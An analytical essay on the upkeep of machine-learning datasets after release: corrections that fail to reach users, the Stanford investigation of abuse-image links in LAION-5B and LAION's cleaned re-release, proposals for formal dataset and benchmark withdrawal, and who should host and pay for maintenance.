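Documentation can help people use rights they already have. A photographer can't complain about a company's use of a picture without knowing that the company used it. The EU summary is meant to give people the facts they need to use their rights under copyright or data protection law. This argument for documentation is convincing for people with a strong legal claim and the money to pursue it, but much less so for a Kenyan labeller whose low wage may be legal.

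Another response is to give the power to someone who reads the documentation on other people's behalf. NeurIPS can refuse to publish a dataset, which matters to authors who want the credit. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest adding a dedicated documentation reviewer whose findings would count towards acceptance. In their later rounds, they needed about an hour per dataset. The track received 987 submissions in 2023, so reading each one once would have taken up to about 1,000 hours, spread over a large pool of reviewers. A documentation reviewer could require an answer about consent before publication, but would usually have to take the dataset makers' word for it.

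## Correcting, maintaining and withdrawing datasets

A datasheet that is accurate at release can be wrong five years later, because people find mistakes in the data or the world changes. Somebody then has to correct, adapt or withdraw the dataset.

To correct a dataset, its makers need a way for people to complain, evidence of the right answer, and a new version number to distinguish new results from old ones. Keeping a dataset current as the world changes usually requires new examples. When makers withdraw a dataset, they stop distributing it. They should also explain why, tell people what to do with existing copies, and decide whether to keep a copy themselves.

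### Corrections that don't reach users

*Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) describes a set of German bank records that the UCI archive has offered since 1994. Researchers use it to test whether a model can predict who is a bad credit risk. The documentation mixes up or misdescribes the codes for eight variables. For instance, it lists housing code 3 as living rent-free, but the code actually means that the customer owns a home. The statistician Ulrike Groemping worked out the right codes from early papers and gave the archive a corrected version in 2019, but researchers have still widely used the original.

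This mistake may hardly affect a model's accuracy, because the codes still separate the same groups of customers. It matters much more to someone studying which customers a model treats unfairly, because they would draw conclusions about the wrong people.

Corrections can also leave several versions in circulation. *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (Luccioni, Corry and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which found that up to 10% of the test images had duplicates in the training data. The researchers replaced the duplicates and released a "fair" version, but others kept using the original. They had some reason to, because scores on the new version aren't comparable with years of published results.

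Updating a dataset as the world changes makes results even harder to compare. WordNet, the source of ImageNet's categories, has entries for "washwoman" and "chimneysweep" but none for "smartphone". Luccioni and colleagues suggest keeping the current version for historical research and deriving a newer one for working systems. Longjohn and colleagues discuss "living" datasets, whose makers keep adding examples and removing outdated ones. Scores from different dates then come from different tests, so a paper has to state which version it used.

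Some datasets change without anyone deciding to change them, because they contain links and the linked pages disappear. One dataset maker interviewed by Zhao and colleagues wrote a program that regularly checks whether each item is still available. Zhao and colleagues recommend holding back some of the collected data as replacements, chosen to keep the mix of people or places the same.

### LAION-5B and the Stanford investigation

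LAION-5B shows how difficult it is to correct or withdraw a very large dataset. LAION, a German nonprofit, assembled it in 2022 from Common Crawl. It contains more than 5.85 billion links to pictures on the web, each with a caption, but not the pictures themselves, so anyone training a model on it has to download them. Developers used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator.

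*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported that links in LAION-5B led to many hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse. David Thiel, who was chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, described the work in an interview, *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023). His team sent the most suspicious links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares pictures with fingerprints of known abuse images, so the researchers never had to download or view the pictures themselves. A Canadian child protection centre checked the matches. The team then searched the dataset for pictures similar to the confirmed ones and found hundreds of thousands of new candidates to send to PhotoDNA.

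The investigators found 1,008 working links to confirmed or likely abuse images, about one in every 5.8 million entries. About 30% of the links they checked were already dead, so people who had downloaded the pictures earlier probably received more of these images. Thiel guessed that the true number was two to five times as high.

LAION (2023) announced on 19 December that it was "temporarily taking down" its datasets. After talking to Hamburg's data protection commissioner, it added that EU law required immediate deletion of the abuse data.

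LAION complained that it had heard about the findings from Bloomberg one day before publication, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. Security researchers normally warn the affected organisation first so that it can act. The complaint seems fair, since an earlier warning could have ended distribution sooner. Stanford had meanwhile reported the links to child protection organisations, which could get the pictures themselves removed. Thiel said that the investigation began because an outside party had noticed suspicious content and failed to get anyone to act. According to 404 Media, chats on LAION's public Discord server show that its leaders already knew such images might be in their data.

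### The cleaned release

LAION (2024) published a corrected version, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024, eight months after the withdrawal. In 2023, a study of how people might slip false pictures into such datasets had led LAION to calculate hashes, short codes that identify files, for the pictures behind its links. Child protection organisations gave it more than 16 million hashes of known abuse images, and it compared them with its own without opening any links.

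LAION removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 from Stanford. (The matches it reports from its three sources add up to 2,861, presumably because the lists overlap.) It calls 2,236 an upper limit, because many of the links were probably dead, and considers claims of "many thousands" refuted. But the figure is an upper limit only on the matches that still work, not on the abuse images in the dataset, so it does not refute those claims. The hashes LAION used match only exact copies, so they could miss a resized copy of a known image, and no list includes images that the child protection organisations have never seen.

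If LAION had published a corrected version with only those links removed, anyone with the old version could have compared the two and obtained a list of links to abuse images. Thiel had raised this problem and argued that the dataset needed a much more drastic revision.

LAION responded by removing far more than it needed to. Its software had scored every picture for how likely it was to be sexual or otherwise unsafe. The "research" version leaves out about 65 million entries with very high scores and suspicious captions, of which only about one in 29,000 was an illegal link. A "research-safe" version leaves out about 176 million entries, including most of the pornography. LAION also removed links to private pictures of children that Human Rights Watch had reported, although these were not abuse images.

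People with old copies can delete every entry that is missing from the new version, without finding out which ones were illegal. LAION says Re-LAION-5B has about 5.53 billion entries, some 320 million fewer than the original, but does not explain why this difference is so much larger than either number of removals. Anyone cleaning an old copy this way will probably lose more data than the announcement suggests.

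### Existing copies and trained models

LAION could take down its own copies and ask others to delete theirs, but nobody can check how many did. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* notes that it is hard to clean an open dataset or stop its distribution when no central authority hosts the data. Anyone who had downloaded all the pictures had illegal images on their drives, and Thiel thought the law on accidental possession was unclear.

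Thiel considered the trained models a bigger problem than the links. Early versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on both pictures of children and pornography, and could combine the two. Removing 2,236 links would not have prevented that. Thiel knew of at least five recent cases in which people appeared to have used related models to make sexual images of schoolchildren. He estimated that thousands of models had been built on one version, Stable Diffusion 1.5. Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) reports that Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, said it had filtered the LAION data before training.

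Stanford recommended that websites stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked safety measures. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) reports that the company Runway removed version 1.5 from Hugging Face around the time when the cleaned dataset was released. The removal made the model harder to find, but people who already had it could keep using and sharing it.

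A regulator can sometimes require a company to delete models as well as data. Luccioni and colleagues describe a settlement in which the US Federal Trade Commission required Ever, a photo storage company, to delete pictures of former users and the models it had trained on users' pictures. Such a requirement can work when one company has both the data and the models, but it would be much harder to enforce against thousands of people with copies of a public model.

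### A procedure for withdrawal

Luccioni and colleagues compared what happened to six datasets after criticism: ImageNet, Tiny Images, MS-Celeb-1M, DukeMTMC, MegaFace and a set of links to YouTube videos of transgender people. MegaFace, a collection of faces from Flickr, closed shortly after The New York Times suggested that it might violate an Illinois privacy law. The reasons given on its website were completed goals and the burden of maintenance. The web page for the YouTube dataset simply disappeared. Only the makers of Tiny Images clearly asked people to stop using the data.

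Luccioni and colleagues propose a six-part report to replace such improvised withdrawals. LAION did not use their form, but its two announcements cover some of the same points.

| Part of the report | What it should contain | What LAION did |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | A public account of the risks and who faces them | Gave the reason at once, in general terms |
| Execution and mitigation | How access will end, how users will find out, and which derived datasets are affected | Took down every copy and derived dataset it could and urged users to delete or clean theirs, but published no list of derived datasets |
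| Appeals | A contact person and a process for challenging the decision | Offered none |
| Timeline | Enough notice for users to respond, or less if people are being harmed | Withdrew the data immediately and gave no date for their return |
| Later access | Rules for keeping a closed copy and letting approved researchers use it | Explained how to clean old copies, but set no rules for studying the original |
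| Publication check | A promise by authors, which conferences would require, that they used no withdrawn data | Could not impose this, but urged laboratories to switch to the new version |

An appeal would make little sense for illegal images but could have been useful for the other 5.8 billion entries. For example, a laboratory halfway through an experiment might have asked when to expect a clean version.

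Luccioni and colleagues illustrate the report with an invented dataset, FaceFeels, of six million faces labelled with emotions. Its makers give 30 days' notice and email everyone who downloaded it, which they can do because they recorded each user's address. LAION tried to reach its users through a notice on its website. People must now give their affiliation before downloading Re-LAION-5B, which should make it easier to warn them in future.

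Lawyers may object to explaining why a dataset was withdrawn, because a frank explanation could be used as an admission in court. Luccioni and colleagues therefore allow dataset makers to be less specific about legal reasons. This is realistic, but it could also let a company cite legal reasons to avoid disclosing an embarrassing one.

The proposal would also give each dataset a DOI, a permanent identifier that leads to the withdrawal report once the data are gone. At the time, only about 3% of computer vision datasets had one, according to a study that Luccioni and colleagues cite. A conference such as NeurIPS or a professional body would run a public register of withdrawn datasets, where anyone could report a problem. The publication check depends on such a register because authors need a way to look up which datasets have been withdrawn.

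Papers With Code came closest to being a register of withdrawn datasets. Its page for Tiny Images had a warning that the dataset "has been retracted and should not be used", and such notices spread to other services, including Google's dataset search. When Meta closed the site, researchers lost the most visible place to check whether a dataset had been withdrawn.

### Withdrawing a benchmark

*Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) extends the procedure to tests for AI models. It recommends creating lists of withdrawn benchmarks, and its sample reports are partly fictional, which suggests that no widely used register existed by then.

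One proposal lists seven reasons to retire a benchmark, including saturation, leaked questions, too many wrong answers and a task that no longer matters. It sets no thresholds and calls for building up precedents, as courts do. Retiring part of a benchmark is often enough. An earlier study found errors in 57% of the virology questions it examined in MMLU, a popular test of general knowledge, but estimated errors in only 6.49% of MMLU's questions overall. It would be reasonable to drop the virology section and correct the rest.

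A benchmark is easier to replace than training data, because developers can run existing models on the new test without retraining them. But companies have little reason to give up a test on which their models do well. San Joaquin and colleagues therefore want outsiders, including government agencies and groups of experts, to be able to declare a benchmark unfit. In their main example, the EU's AI Office would review tests of dangerous abilities, publish a list of the unfit ones, and require companies to update their documents, and benchmark makers could appeal. This would be useful for abandoned benchmarks, but it would give the AI Office considerable influence over how companies measure safety, so independent reviewers would need to decide the appeals.

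### Sharing responsibility after release

Peng and colleagues studied three face datasets and concluded that dataset makers can't foresee most harms and need to keep managing a dataset after release. They call this stewarding. They also separate responsibility from blame: a conference, for example, may have done nothing wrong and still be in the best position to prevent a harm.

They recommend that makers write licences that explicitly cover trained models. The Montreal Data License is a standard licence for this. Makers should keep the licence and other documents in a permanent repository. If they withdraw a dataset, they should try to have a notice displayed wherever copies or derived datasets remain. They should also review how people use the data and change the terms if necessary. They could approve some kinds of derived datasets in advance and require permission for the rest. For riskier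 data, they could review each access request, as the organisers of a research contest called the Fragile Families Challenge did with data about American families.

Peng and colleagues propose that conferences require authors to name their datasets, justify the choice, confirm that they followed the terms and check for withdrawals. They also tentatively suggest that conferences review plans for a dataset before collection begins. Such a review might have helped with LAION-5B. Thiel thinks that LAION could have filtered out every known abuse image during collection if it had consulted a child protection organisation, and a reviewer could have asked whether it had done so.

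Peng and colleagues want people who use a dataset to read its documentation, consider whether it suits their purpose, and state clearly in their papers which version they used. They also want researchers to study old datasets routinely rather than wait for a scandal.

These recommendations depend on people being willing to cooperate, and Peng and colleagues leave out malicious users and most commercial use. LAION advised against using its data in products, but Knowing Machines, a research project on datasets, reports that developers largely ignored the warning. LAION repeats the advice for Re-LAION-5B but releases it under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use. Peng and colleagues would presumably want the licence and the advice to be consistent.

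Dataset makers told Peng and colleagues that creating datasets already earned too little credit and that further duties might discourage people from doing it. Peng and colleagues accept this and hope that conferences will reward datasets more. Until conferences do, it seems sensible to ask more of the makers of risky or heavily used datasets than of other dataset makers.

### Where to keep datasets

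Dataset makers often host their data on their own websites, which tend to disappear when the makers change jobs. This may be improving. *Characterizing Datasets for LLM-based Requirements Engineering* (2025) examined 62 public datasets for research on using language models to plan software. Half of the datasets from before 2020 were on project websites or older repositories, while those released since 2022 are increasingly on GitHub, Hugging Face and Zenodo, a general research repository.

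University archives offer more stability. ICPSR, a social science archive at the University of Michigan, gets part of its money from member institutions, and Harvard's Dataverse lets researchers deposit their own files. Both suit finished datasets of moderate size, such as surveys, better than collections of billions of pictures or data that change every week.

Most people in machine learning already look for data in repositories such as Hugging Face, Kaggle and UCI. Longjohn and colleagues, whose university runs UCI, suggest that these repositories could require a contact person for each dataset, assign a new version number whenever a file changes, check datasets before release, and collect complaints. If makers withdrew a dataset, its page would remain, with the original description and the reasons for the withdrawal.

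A general repository has trouble checking quality because its staff can't be experts in medicine, banking and botany at once. Longjohn and colleagues suggest recruiting outside reviewers, much as journals do. Some repositories, including Zenodo, are meant to provide storage and don't review data. As happened with the German bank records, a faulty version can stay in wide use even when the archive has a correction.

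In *Lessons from Archives*, Jo and Gebru (2019) draw on the much older profession of archivists and want data collection to become a specialism within machine learning, with its own institutions and procedures. As *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020) summarises their argument, archivists have long dealt with questions of consent, power and privacy. In a community archive, the people the records describe build the collection and in effect own it.

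This model would have given the community at Gila River a say before researchers used its health records to test algorithms. It is much harder to apply to data from the whole web. Knowing Machines calculates that viewing every picture in LAION-5B, at one per second, would take 781 years of full-time work. Archivists could still decide which sources to include and which groups to consult, even if they couldn't inspect each picture.

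Repositories can also fail. *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure and its diffusion* (2026) warns of an "emerging repository persistence crisis" in research generally, in which some repositories worsen the loss of records. Keeping the documents in at least two places is therefore safer, and a withdrawal notice is so small that a second copy takes almost no storage.

### Deletion, evidence and access

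Deleting a harmful dataset can also destroy evidence. Crawford and Paglen, who criticised ImageNet's categories of people, worried that if a dataset disappears while systems trained on it remain in use, nobody can study what those systems learned. Luccioni and colleagues propose that makers keep a closed copy for approved researchers. In the FaceFeels example, the laboratory lets people use its copy to audit existing systems but not to build new ones.

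Under that plan, however, the laboratory keeps six million faces of people who never agreed to it. An audit may be a good enough reason to keep some of them, but the people in the pictures should have a way to object, and in the sample report only users of the data can appeal. The law bars an ordinary research group from keeping abuse images. The group can still keep the captions, statistics and documents of a dataset that contained them, provided that they don't lead anyone to the images.

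The choice between open and controlled access is less clear. LAION argues that an open dataset is safer because anyone can inspect it, and Thiel agrees that his investigation was possible only because LAION had been open about its data. He suspects that other image generators have similar problems that outsiders can't check. Restricting access would also exclude some critics. Bandy and Vincent could study BookCorpus only because a security flaw let them download it.

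But an open dataset can't be recalled once other people have downloaded it. *HABIT* (2026), a dataset of videos for training robots, was recorded by roughly ten people. If one of them asks to withdraw before release, the makers delete everything that shows that person. After release, the makers remove the videos from the copies they control within fourteen business days, but they warn in the consent form that they can't recover copies other people have downloaded. Participants therefore know about this limit before they agree, whereas the people in LAION-5B had no such warning.

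Registration is a reasonable compromise for many datasets. It lets makers warn users and allows outside inspection, as long as the makers don't turn away critics or people without a university address. It is not enough for data that could seriously hurt someone, because one registered user can leak a copy.

### Who pays for upkeep

When each research group has to maintain its own data, many datasets are little used, as has happened in research on self-driving cars. Yoo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm*, found more than 640 papers since 2012 that introduced new recordings of real driving, from nearly 50 countries. But most researchers still use a handful of datasets, recorded in a few cities in the United States, Germany and Singapore.

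Yoo and colleagues attribute this partly to poor maintenance. Download links break, hosting expires, and old code stops working with current software. The makers are supposed to fix these problems, but students graduate, researchers move on and grants end. Users then choose the few datasets that somebody reliably looks after. This account is plausible, but they did not count how many of the 640 datasets had broken links, so it is hard to say how much of the neglect is due to poor maintenance.

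Some neglected data are worth keeping. Yoo and colleagues tested an image-description model on pictures from a little-used dataset recorded in northern Europe. The model recognised light fog in 56% of daytime pictures but only 9% of those taken at night. A developer who tested only on popular datasets might have missed this difference.

One proposal is for a shared platform that would host driving data permanently, keep track of versions and let anyone submit corrections. One group could contribute recordings and another the labels. Its proponents acknowledge that the platform could lose its funding, and say that no single institution should control it. Their model is iNaturalist, a website where volunteers record plants and animals. Its steering committee is drawn from several organisations.

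Yoo and colleagues do not estimate the cost. If each of the 640 datasets needed two days of work a year, the platform would need about six full-time staff, plus storage, which could be expensive for video. An industry that runs commercial robotaxis can afford that many staff. The difficulty is that every company and university would benefit even if somebody else paid.

There are several possible sources of support, each with drawbacks. Longjohn and colleagues note that a US National Science Foundation programme supports data repositories, but grants for repositories can end, just as grants for datasets can. Companies can host data cheaply until their priorities change, as Meta's did with Papers With Code. Volunteers run some respected journals and might review datasets if universities counted it as academic service, but few would want to spend years repairing download links. Membership fees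 are steadier, though they would have to be low enough for poorer universities to afford. Luccioni and colleagues want large conferences and industry bodies to pay for the register of withdrawn datasets, which seems fair because their members would use it most.

Some datasets deserve more spending than others. Critics of the shared platform might argue that people ignore many driving datasets because the data is poor, and Yoo and colleagues concede that nobody has a systematic way to identify the poor ones. Luccioni and colleagues advise makers who can no longer maintain a dataset properly to withdraw it carefully. That is good advice for a collection of faces, but it could deprive users of a harmless recording of foggy roads. An archive could keep such a recording unchanged, with a notice that nobody is maintaining it.
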